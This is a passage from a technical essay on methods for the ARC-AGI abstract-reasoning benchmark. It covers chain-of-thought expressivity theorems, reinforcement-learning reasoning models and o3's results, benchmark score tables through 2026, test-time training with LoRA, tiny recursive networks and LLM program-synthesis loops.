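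Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, also from 2023, shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the amount of intermediate text it writes. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the range expands only slightly. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can recognise every regular language, which covers any problem solvable in one reading with a fixed amount of memory, including the cups problem. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the same year, *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, by Feng, Zhang and colleagues, proved a similar gap for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Again assuming that TC0 and NC1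 differ, a transformer of bounded depth that must answer at once would need to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, while one of constant size can solve it by writing out the steps.

Together these results show that a network with a fixed number of layers can, with a chain of thought, run a procedure whose length depends on the problem, as a program with a loop does. This removes the in-principle objection that a fixed number of layers rules out such procedures.

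However, the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a model facing a new puzzle will choose the right procedure. Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers, and those that learned from worked steps became nearly perfect at tasks that those trained on answers alone failed. But the researchers supplied the correct steps, so the experiment is evidence that a model can learn a procedure from demonstrations, not that it can invent one for a novel task. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas ARC grids have at most 900 cells, so a large enough network could in principle handle them in one pass.

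Another practical difference is that a computer executes a thousand steps of a program without error, whereas a model that gets each step right with probability 0.999, and never notices a mistake, completes them all correctly only 37% of the time. Reasoning models do check and correct their own work, which raises that figure, but the theorems don't establish by how much.

A chain of thought could perform the symbolic search itself for the recolour-and-shift puzzle. Each of the 342 programs of up to two operations produces 25 cells across the two examples, so writing out every result takes 8,550 digits. Programs of up to three operations would take more than 150,000 digits, and with a language of 30 operations, the programs of length four alone would take about 20 million. Pruning would reduce these totals, but blind enumeration in text soon becomes impractical. A model that solves puzzles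 with long solutions by reasoning must therefore propose far fewer candidates than an enumerator does.

### Training a model to reason

Early chains of thought imitated human writing. Current reasoning models learn them mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of supplying examples to copy. Developers collect problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics and code with tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make the chains that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the chains tend to grow longer, and the model more often tries an approach, checks it and backtracks.

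In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example, a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from an ordinary language model using reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of human reasoning. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Majority voting over several samples raised the score to 86.7%.

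Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.5 improves reliability. The old model needs 100 attempts to reach an 87% chance of success and the new one needs three, but both can solve the task. Raising p from zero would give the model a new ability.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting the problems that at least one of k samples solved. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. This suggests that the training made the models concentrate on approaches they already had and even abandon some useful ones.

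When k is large, a model can pass this test by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked a sample of hard problems by hand and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for most of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (also 2025), but counted a sample only if its reasoning was sound too. Under that rule, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL*, from the same year, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems than was usual. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed on every attempt.

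The experiment closest to novel tasks is *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues. They taught a model made-up functions that alter strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required it to apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had never seen combined, and it improved on chains of more than two functions. This is the same kind of step as combining a recolouring with a shift. I think recombination should count as a new ability, because a combination that the old model would produce once in a billion attempts was out of its reach in practice. However, none of these studies shows a model acquiring an ingredient it had no trace of before, and rewarding correct answers cannot strengthen a chain of reasoning that the model never writes.

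### OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

At the end of 2024, direct prediction by language models was still weak on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the semi-private tasks and o1-preview 18%, both with a single answer, according to ARC Prize (2024). OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. ARC Prize had tested it on the same 100 tasks in two settings with different numbers of samples, and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

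| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

OpenAI never sold this version of the model, so the costs are estimates. The organisers based the current estimates on the price of a later product, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. Their paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) had estimated the same two runs at $200 and $20,000 per task. The token counts are more reliable than the costs. Chollet noted that one could pay a person about $5 to solve a task.

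The result was a large jump, but repeated sampling was expensive. Multiplying the samples by 171 added 11.8 points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate had continued, getting from 87.5% to 100% would have taken a further 230-fold increase in samples, roughly, and cost about a million dollars per task. Even with 1,024 samples, the model failed about 9% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, including some that people find easy.

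It is unclear how much of the score came from familiarity with the format. OpenAI told the organisers that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it had less test-time computation, was tuned for chat and products, and had not been trained directly on the puzzles. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Because all three changed at once, the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

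### Search over programs, or one model writing text

Chollet interpreted the December result as a new kind of program synthesis. In his view, a plain language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves the one that matches the prompt, so it fails when no stored program fits. He thought o3 could also recombine these programs. Each chain of thought is a program in natural language, and the model searches through possible chains until it finds one that works. Chollet speculated that the search might resemble that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches a tree of possible moves and uses a network to decide which branches to explore. In o3, a separate evaluator model would guide the search.

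Chollet also pointed out two differences from ordinary program search. A computer cannot run a chain of thought on the examples as it can run a program, so another model must judge the chain of thought and may judge it wrongly on unfamiliar problems. The system also depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero taught itself.

In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argued that o3 does not use tree search. He described it as a single model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, that writes its reasoning from beginning to end, with extra samples used only for a vote. OpenAI had already reported o1 results using a majority vote over 64 samples, and its employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert showed that drawing 1,024 samples per task was enough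 to explain the very high cost that had led to speculation about elaborate search. At o1's price, about $5,000 per task works out to some 78,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for one chain of thought.

The published token counts support Lambert on this point. On the semi-private tasks, the model used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, with a difference of less than half a per cent. Independent runs of one model would produce this result, but a search that explored more deeply with a larger budget probably would not. On the public tasks, the model used about 46,000 tokens per sample with six samples and 23,000 with 1,024, which does not suggest deeper exploration either. Six months later, ARC Prize recalled in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that OpenAI had told it to set a number of samples separately from the reasoning effort.

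OpenAI has not said how it chose among the 1,024 answers, and it could have used a judge as well as a vote. A single chain can also contain a search, in which the model tries a rule, finds that it fails on the second example and goes back. Chollet's description may therefore fit what happens inside the text even if no separate procedure surrounds it. The disagreement is about whether the search happens in the model's own text or in software around it. On either account this was not explicit symbolic search, because no exact rule outside the network decided which chain passed.

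Some later evidence comes from open-weight models. R1-Zero's training in January 2025 needed no human-written chains of thought, which weakens Chollet's second point. But the released R1 scored only 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, so it was still unclear whether text alone would match o3. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which also has open weights, scored 89.0%, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. An open-weight model leaves much less room for a hidden search procedure than a commercial one. A single network writing text can apparently reach the level for which o3 needed 1,024 samples.

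Chollet also concluded that no amount of extra computation would have got such results from GPT-4, but this deserves some doubt. Greenblatt had already raised GPT-4o from 5% to 43% by sampling thousands of programs and checking them exactly. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, a commentary on the episode, suggested that the 2024 results might be called "the bitter lesson of ARC", after computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more data and computation beat systems with built-in knowledge.

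### Scores from early 2025 to November 2026

Scores fell almost to zero when ARC-AGI-2 introduced harder puzzles in March 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0% and R1 0.3%, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. In June the highest score among the major reasoning systems was 8.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the organisers thought the uniformly poor results strongly suggested a limitation common to all of them. That summer xAI's Grok 4 reached about 16%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Scores then rose quickly, with Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% by February 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

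The table shows a few of the models, with the reasoning effort where the tests varied it. A dash means that the score's source does not give a price.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53% | — | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| June 2025 | o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
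| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | — | 89.2% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | — | 92.5% | — |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max) | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | — | 95.0% | — |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | — | 94.2% | — |
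| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | — | 95.8% | — |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models. Ten entries in the organisers' list between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%, so they probably all fail the same one or two tasks, because those tasks are either hard or ambiguous. ARC-AGI-2 still leaves a little room for higher scores, though GPT-6.2 is already far above the average person's 60%.

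The price per task fell along with the errors. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents a task than o3 had nineteen months earlier at $4,560, a more than 200,000-fold drop in price. Some of that gain may come from training data that contains the public puzzles or very similar ones.

Longer reasoning by the same model has raised scores much less. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several effort settings. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 88.0% at low effort for $0.67 a task, 91.5% at medium for $0.91, 92.0% at high for $1.04 and 92.5% at maximum for $2.33. The last step more than doubled the price and added half a point. On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort raised the score from 62.2% to 71.7%, but going from medium to high added only 0.4 points, or half of one task. DeepSeek's model gained more from higher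 effort on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 46%, 56% and 61.4% at its three settings, though the second increase was about half the first.

In 2025, spending more on inference sometimes did not improve results. OpenAI's o3-pro cost eight times as much per ARC-AGI-1 task as o3 at high effort and scored 59.3% against 60.8%. When the benchmark's organisers compared o3 at medium and high effort on tasks that both solved, the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. They also found that the model was wrong most often on the tasks where it reasoned longest. The long reasoning may not have caused the errors, because hard puzzles lead to both long chains and wrong answers. DeepSeek's model solved at least three public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at high effort that it failed at maximum effort, presumably by chance.

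ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the levelling-off as typical of reasoning models. One explanation, based on the sampling formula, is that extra effort first solves the tasks the model could nearly solve already, leaving those for which it lacks the idea. Longer thinking alone therefore cannot explain the rise from 2.9% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's 2026 models must also have gained better reasoning habits or more relevant knowledge from training. How much of that training resembled the puzzles is unknown, because the companies do not publish it. Reasoning at test time was still necessary in 2025. xAI's Grok 3, which answered without it, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while the smaller Grok 3 Mini, with a little reasoning, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about the same price.

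## Updating weights or internal states on each task

Test-time training updates a model's weights for each puzzle, whereas longer reasoning and repeated sampling leave them unchanged. The solver runs gradient descent on the puzzle's few example pairs, then answers the test input with the adjusted weights. It usually discards the adjustments before the next puzzle. Some systems adjust only a short list of numbers that represents the puzzle, and a few start from random weights and train only on that puzzle.

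### Training on the example pairs

The usual method starts with a language model already trained on many puzzles in the ARC format. Three pairs are too few for ordinary training, so the solver first makes more problems from them by hiding the output of one pair, putting the other two pairs in the prompt and having the model predict the hidden grid. Three choices of hidden pair and two orders for the others give six training problems.

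Rotations and reflections give eight versions of each of the six problems. The nine colours other than black can also be swapped in 9! = 362,880 ways, which brings the total to about 17 million problems, of which a solver uses a small sample. Each change applies to the whole puzzle, so it can change the rule too. For example, a quarter turn clockwise changes "shift right" to "shift down". This does no harm, because the model infers the rule from the pairs in the prompt, which are rotated too.

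Most solvers then leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them. The method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces each large weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. B has 4,000 rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns, so at r = 16 the two hold 128,000 numbers between them. The solver starts with BA = 0 and repeats the update

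(A, B) ← (A, B) − η ∇L(A, B), with L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | Cᵢ, xᵢ)

xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and hidden output of training problem i, Cᵢ is the set of pairs in its prompt, and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole correct grid. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss L rises with each number in A and B, so subtracting a small multiple η of it makes the correct grids more probable. A cell whose correct colour has probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a cell at 0.99 adds 0.01, so the updates depend mostly on the cells where the correct colour still has a lower probability.

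Finally, the solver predicts the test output for many rotated and recoloured versions of the puzzle, reverses the changes on each predicted grid and takes a vote. Mistakes that depend on orientation or a particular colour tend to show up in only some versions.

### What a few pairs can teach

The recolour-and-shift puzzle has two examples, so the prompt holds one and the model predicts the other. When the prompt shows the blue figure turning green, the hidden pair contains a red figure. A model that infers "only blue cells turn green" gets this pair wrong, and the updates push it towards recolouring every figure, whatever its colour. A program check would accept the rule "turn blue and red cells green" because it fits both examples. A model that must predict the red figure's output from the blue example can't rely on having seen both colours. Hiding a pair therefore rewards generalisation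 in a way that testing a program on all the pairs does not.

The reverse case is less useful because Example 2 fits a shift down as well as a shift right, so a prompt with only that pair doesn't settle the direction. The hidden answer is a shift right in the original puzzle, but if the solver reflects the puzzle across its main diagonal, Example 2 stays the same and the hidden answer becomes a shift down. Training on both versions pushes the weights in opposite directions. The model can still get both right by memorising the two inputs, but that doesn't help with the test grid.

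The 17 million variants contain no more information about the rule than the original pairs do. They add the solver designer's assumption that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still a sensible puzzle. Gradient descent also starts from the model's existing weights, and a short run on a small adapter is unlikely to produce an operation entirely absent from those weights. Ouellette designed an experiment to measure how far test-time training reaches beyond combinations the model was already trained on.

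In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested whether some of the benefit comes from practice with the format, whatever the example pairs contain. They trained a fresh adapter for a 7-billion-parameter language model on the examples of each of 40 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model solved 2% of the puzzles with no training, 8% after light training and 10% after heavy training. When the researchers randomised the example outputs but kept the structure of the grids, it solved 2% after training.

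The correct outputs therefore seem to matter, but the evidence is a single run on 40 puzzles, where 10% is four puzzles and 2% is about one. Random outputs may also do enough harm to cancel a real benefit from practice, so training on correct examples from a different puzzle would have been a better control. The same paper reports a larger difference in the same direction for an adapter trained in advance on 128 rules for manipulating lists. It scored 40% on 60 rules it had never seen, against 6% when its training labels were wrong. Training in advance helped little on ARC, where an adapter trained on 200 other puzzles raised the score on new ones only from 3% to 5%.

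### From the ARChitects to NVARC

Test-time training became prominent on ARC in 2024. Akyürek and colleagues reached 53% on public puzzles, and a joint entry from MIT and Cornell scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, 2024). The ARChitects team scored 53.5% on the private tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the ARChitects chose their answers, which drew partly on older search methods.

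The model writes a grid cell by cell and gives each possible colour a probability. The ARChitects followed every choice of colour for as long as the probability of the grid so far stayed above a cut-off, instead of sampling colours at random. With a cut-off of 10%, at most ten complete grids can remain, because the probabilities of all grids add up to one. If the correct grid has a probability of 15%, this search will always find it, whereas ten random samples would include it about 80% of the time.

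The system then ranked the surviving grids by multiplying each grid's probabilities across several rotated or recoloured views of the puzzle. A grid with a probability of 30% in each of three views scores 0.027. It ranks above a grid with 80%, 40% and 1%, which scores 0.0032 despite having the highest single probability. The procedure branches and prunes as a symbolic solver does, but it uses the network's probabilities to choose which branches to keep.

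Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget at NVIDIA built NVARC, the 2025 winner. It followed the ARChitects' design, with a 4-billion-parameter language model and a rank-256 adapter for each puzzle. It also had components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network. Before the contest, the team trained the language model on 3.26 million augmented samples, many from synthetic puzzles. The system scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top private score a year later was 91.25%.

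It is hard to tell how much of NVARC's score came from the synthetic puzzles. The closest evidence is from Nguyen and Trinh, who continued training the model NVARC released and measured the effect on the semi-private tasks. The released model averaged 28.96. Further training on 1,920 real tasks raised the average to 31.72, and better use of the four GPUs raised it to 33.06. Nguyen and Trinh also generated 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 rules and checked that each task's examples ruled out the closest rival rules. Training on all of these synthetic tasks together with the real ones gave a score of 28.61.

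The starting model had already trained on NVARC's synthetic puzzles, so these runs do not show that synthetic data is useless. They suggest that adding more had stopped helping, or that the new puzzles were too unlike the real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in 10% of the new puzzles' pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. Nguyen and Trinh also found that scores from identical NVARC runs had a standard deviation of about two points. The 31.53% that Case and Danger got by adding AlexNot is 2.6 points above the released model's average, so the gain may be partly luck.

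### Starting from random weights

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a model with 76,000 parameters. Unlike a language model, which has already been trained on an enormous amount of data, CompressARC starts each puzzle with random weights. It trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, then outputs one answer.

The method applies the minimum description length principle, the same one that leads a symbolic solver to try short programs first. Imagine sending the puzzle to someone as a compressed file. The file would contain a network, a random-looking code z that the network turns into grids, and a list of corrections for the cells it gets wrong. Training looks for the network and code that make the file shortest, and the quantity it minimises has roughly this form:

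bits for z + bits for the weights + bits for the corrections

The first two terms penalise complexity and the third penalises errors. All three vary smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce them together, whereas a symbolic solver has to try one program after another. The network generates every grid in the puzzle, including the missing test output. The error term leaves out that grid because its cells are unknown, so the network fills them in with whatever follows from the shortest description of the other grids.

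For the recolour-and-shift puzzle, a network that stored each output's green cells separately would need a longer file than one that reused a single operation for both outputs. A network that reuses the operation is also more likely to get the test right.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues stress that it uses no branching search. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored about as high as Wind's solver and not far below FairlySymbolic, both of which search over a list of hand-written operations. CompressARC has no such list, but its designers also gave it prior knowledge by building the puzzles' symmetries into the architecture, so it doesn't have to learn them.

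### Recursive networks and the vector for each puzzle

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is another small network that trains only on puzzles. It has two connected parts, one of which updates its internal state more often than the other, and an outer loop that passes the result through the whole network again. Its designers credited its performance to the division into fast and slow parts. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also removed or replaced components to see which ones mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two-part design, but the outer loop accounted for a substantial part of the performance, mostly through its effect on training.

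Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the loop and drops the hierarchy. One network of 7 million parameters holds the input grid x, a current answer y and a latent state z, which is a set of numbers that the network carries from one pass to the next and never outputs. It works like this:

```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:
        z = network(x, y, z)
    y = network(y, z)
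```

The inner loop updates the latent state using the current answer, and the last line updates the answer. During training, the network receives feedback on its answer after each round, so it learns both to produce a first answer and to improve a flawed one. This repetition lets the model process a puzzle through hundreds of layers without needing hundreds of layers of weights. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

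The loop resembles a chain of thought that uses numbers in place of text, but *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that it mostly applies a rule the network learned by gradient descent before the test input arrived. A model of this family never receives the example pairs alongside the test input. Each pair is a separate training item, and the only link between the examples and the test is the puzzle embedding, a learned list of numbers that identifies the puzzle. Chollet and colleagues call such models "zero-pretraining", which means that training covers the examples of the puzzles in the test, along with many other puzzles.

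TRM is also larger than its reputation suggests if its embeddings are counted. Vakde, an independent researcher, points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026) that TRM's training adjusts more than 100 million embedding numbers besides the 7 million weights. Vakde would call the 7 million "active" weights and thinks the embeddings make the model more like a lookup table.

Vakde's own model is a plain transformer with eight layers and no recursion. It trains from scratch on all the puzzles together in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and its scores of 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 match TRM's. The 67 cents in the title is the cost of training and answering for the whole set. Removing the embedding for each puzzle lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24%, as did giving the model each cell's position as a single running number instead of separate coordinates. Training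 on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, lowered it to 20%.

The last of these figures matters most for novel tasks. It equals CompressARC's score, although the two networks have little in common, so about 20% may be near the limit of what gradient descent can learn from the pairs of one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with this kind of architecture. The other 24 points came from training on other puzzles at the same time. Vakde says that every concept the evaluation puzzles need also appears in the training puzzles, so only the particular combination is new to the model.

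Work on VARC supports a similar reading. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat each grid as an image on a larger canvas, train an 18-million-parameter vision network on ARC data and then fine-tune it on each new puzzle. VARC scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes a follow-up, Embed-TTT, which froze the network and trained only the vector that represents the puzzle. This alone solved a significant fraction of the tasks, and then training the other weights brought a moderate further gain. If a new vector is enough, the network must already hold the operations, and test-time training only has to select and combine them.

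*ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by the developer N8Programs, lists a transformer with 50 million parameters that solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with a single answer. With training on each puzzle at test time and a vote among 128 answers to altered versions of the puzzle, it solved 47.75%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test-time training, because the second score also depends on voting and allows two attempts per test input. A version with 440 million parameters scored 9.25% with a single answer, so the extra size helped little, although that version trained on about a quarter as much data.

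| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| HRM (semi-private tasks) | — | 32% | 2% |
| Vakde's transformer | — | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 7 million, plus embeddings | 45% | 8% |
| N8Programs' transformer | 50 million | 47.75% | — |
| VARC | 18 million | 54.5% | — |

On ARC-AGI-2, later recursive models gained more from longer training than from better design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with the same training as TRM. URM, a related model with twice as many blocks, was trained for twice as many passes through the data and reached 53.8% and 16.0%. In Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, doubling TRM's training and adding generated puzzles raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from about 8% to about 15%.

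Long training is a problem in a contest that hides the puzzles until the timed run begins. According to R. McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), training TRM takes about 750,000 steps on batches of 768 examples, while the contest leaves time for about 15,000 steps on batches of 384, or a hundredth of the examples. McGovern therefore trained on public puzzles beforehand and fine-tuned on the hidden ones, returning to the ARChitects' approach.

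### Gradient descent as a search through programs

Chollet and colleagues think of the weights after test-time training as a "task-specific solver program", and ARC Prize (2025) describes this training as a counterpart to program synthesis "in weights space". On this view, each setting of the weights is a candidate program, the loss on the examples is its score, and each update moves to a slightly better candidate.

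The comparison is closest in systems that search over vectors. *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, by Bonnet and Macfarlane, describes a system in which one network turns the example pairs into a vector that represents a program. Gradient descent then improves the vector, and a second network applies it to the test input. Embed-TTT does much the same when it adjusts only the puzzle's vector.

A gradient gives far more guidance than a failed program. When "repaint green, then shift down" fails on an example, a simple enumerator can only move on to the next candidate. One gradient calculation estimates which way to change each of perhaps two million numbers in an adapter to reduce the error, and it takes only a few times as much compute as running the network once. This is why the approach can work without enumerating candidates. CompressARC is the clearest case because it minimises description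 length, as symbolic solvers do.

Gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and keeps no list of alternatives to try. If the path leads to a wrong rule that fits the example pairs, more steps make the model more confident in that rule. Restarting with different random numbers can lead to a different rule. Vakde's model solves 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one run, but several runs together solved 55%. The 11-point difference comes from correct answers that the system produced but had no reliable way to select. N8Programs recovered part of a similar gap by pooling the votes of three separately trained copies, which raised the score from 47.75% to 51.50%. A second network trained to tell right answers from wrong ones did not improve the vote.

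A low loss on the examples is weaker evidence that an adapter has learned the rule than an exact match is for a program, because an adapter with 128,000 parameters is large enough to memorise the example outputs without learning anything about shifting. The adapter's output is also approximate, so unlike a correct program, it can make small errors that add up over a grid of 900 cells, as they do over a long chain of thought.

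If a task has three example pairs, a solver could hold one out to check the trained model, leaving only two for training. If it then retrains on all three, it answers with weights that it never checked. A symbolic solver can use every pair both to find a program and to test it, although Li and colleagues found that a program that fits every pair can still be wrong on the test input.

No method in this family performs explicit symbolic search by the test adopted at the start, because no exact rule outside the network decides which candidate passes. Their successes are therefore evidence that weights can partly replace programs on ARC-AGI-1, mostly when related puzzles are available for training. The evidence on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. CompressARC scored 4%, or about five of 120 puzzles, compared with 16 puzzles for AlexNot and three for FairlySymbolic. Under the contest's limits on hardware and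 time, Nguyen and Trinh's best result with test-time training was 34.86, from a single run, while a reasoning model that could run its programs on the examples reached 56.67. The reasoning model was also far larger, so the difference cannot all be due to its ability to test programs on the examples.

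## Models that write and run programs

Enumerating Python programs to solve a puzzle takes far too long, but a language model trained on a lot of code can write a plausible one straight away. The model makes mistakes, but running its programs in an interpreter can catch many of them. A series of ARC solvers has worked this way since 2024.

### The loop on one puzzle

The model reads the example pairs and writes a function that should turn each input into its output. An interpreter runs the function on the example inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs cell by cell. If any cell is wrong, the software sends the model its function with a list of the errors, and the model writes a new version. This repeats until a function gets every example right or the budget runs out.

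For the recolour-and-shift puzzle, suppose the model first writes this:

```
def transform(grid):
    out = []
    for row in grid:
        green = [3 if cell != 0 else 0 for cell in row]
        out.append(green[-1:] + green[:-1])
    return out
```

The expression `green[-1:]` is the last cell of the row, so the function moves that cell to the front instead of dropping it. The function gets Example 1 right because nothing in that grid touches the right edge. In Example 2, the red cell at the end of the top row reappears as a green cell in the top left corner, and the software reports that row 1, column 1 is 3 instead of 0. The model replaces `green[-1:]` with `[0]`, and the new function gets both examples and the test right. The first version would have failed the test because the test figure has a cell on the right edge.

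pivotools' *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* gives a similar example, in which a model's first function fails, the model wonders whether the rule involves gravity, and its second function passes.

The neural part of the system proposes and revises functions. The symbolic part is the Python language, the exact execution of each function and the rejection of any that gets an example wrong. The loop therefore counts as explicit symbolic search under the test adopted at the start, with a network choosing the candidates. DreamCoder's network also guides the choice of candidates, but it only estimates which operations are likely, whereas a language model writes whole programs and can use error reports to revise them.

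This kind of guidance can greatly shorten a search. A language with 30 operations has about 6.6 × 10^11 eight-step programs. If a model gives the right next operation a probability of one half at every step, it writes the whole solution about once in 2^8 = 256 attempts. Feedback can reduce the number further, because a model that has the recolouring and the direction right but the edge wrong has to change only one expression.

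The drawback of sampling programs is incomplete coverage. The model may never write a program to which it assigns very low probability, and it may write its most probable wrong program hundreds of times.

On harder puzzles, passing the examples is also weaker evidence that a program is correct. Nguyen and Trinh tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, on ARC-AGI-2, and 22 of the 98 programs that fitted every example (22%) were wrong on the test. Li and colleagues' figure for ARC-AGI-1 was about 9%. The two studies used different models, so the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 may not explain the whole increase.

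### From thousands of programs to a few dozen

Greenblatt's 2024 solver, which scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1, relied mainly on generating many programs, but it also revised some of them. It picked the most promising failed programs, showed GPT-4o each one's output next to the expected output, and sampled many corrections.

Jeremy Berman's December 2024 solver centred on revising programs. It scored each Python program by how well it did on the examples and kept the best as parents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then given the parents' mistakes and generated new versions. FairlySymbolic also evolves its programs, but it has no language model to identify which part of a program caused an error. Berman's solver scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

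SOAR, a system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues (2025), also trains the model that writes the programs. Most programs in a search fail and would normally provide nothing to learn from, but SOAR pairs failed programs with puzzles they do solve and adds these pairs to its training data. For example, it can use "repaint green, then shift down", which fails on the recolour-and-shift puzzle, as the solution to a new puzzle whose outputs are the grids the program produced. DreamCoder similarly trains on tasks made from random programs, but SOAR's puzzles come from attempts at real tasks, so they are probably closer to what the model has to solve. ARC Prize, which gave SOAR second place in its 2025 paper awards, reports that the system raised open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52% without a hand-made DSL or a set of human solutions.

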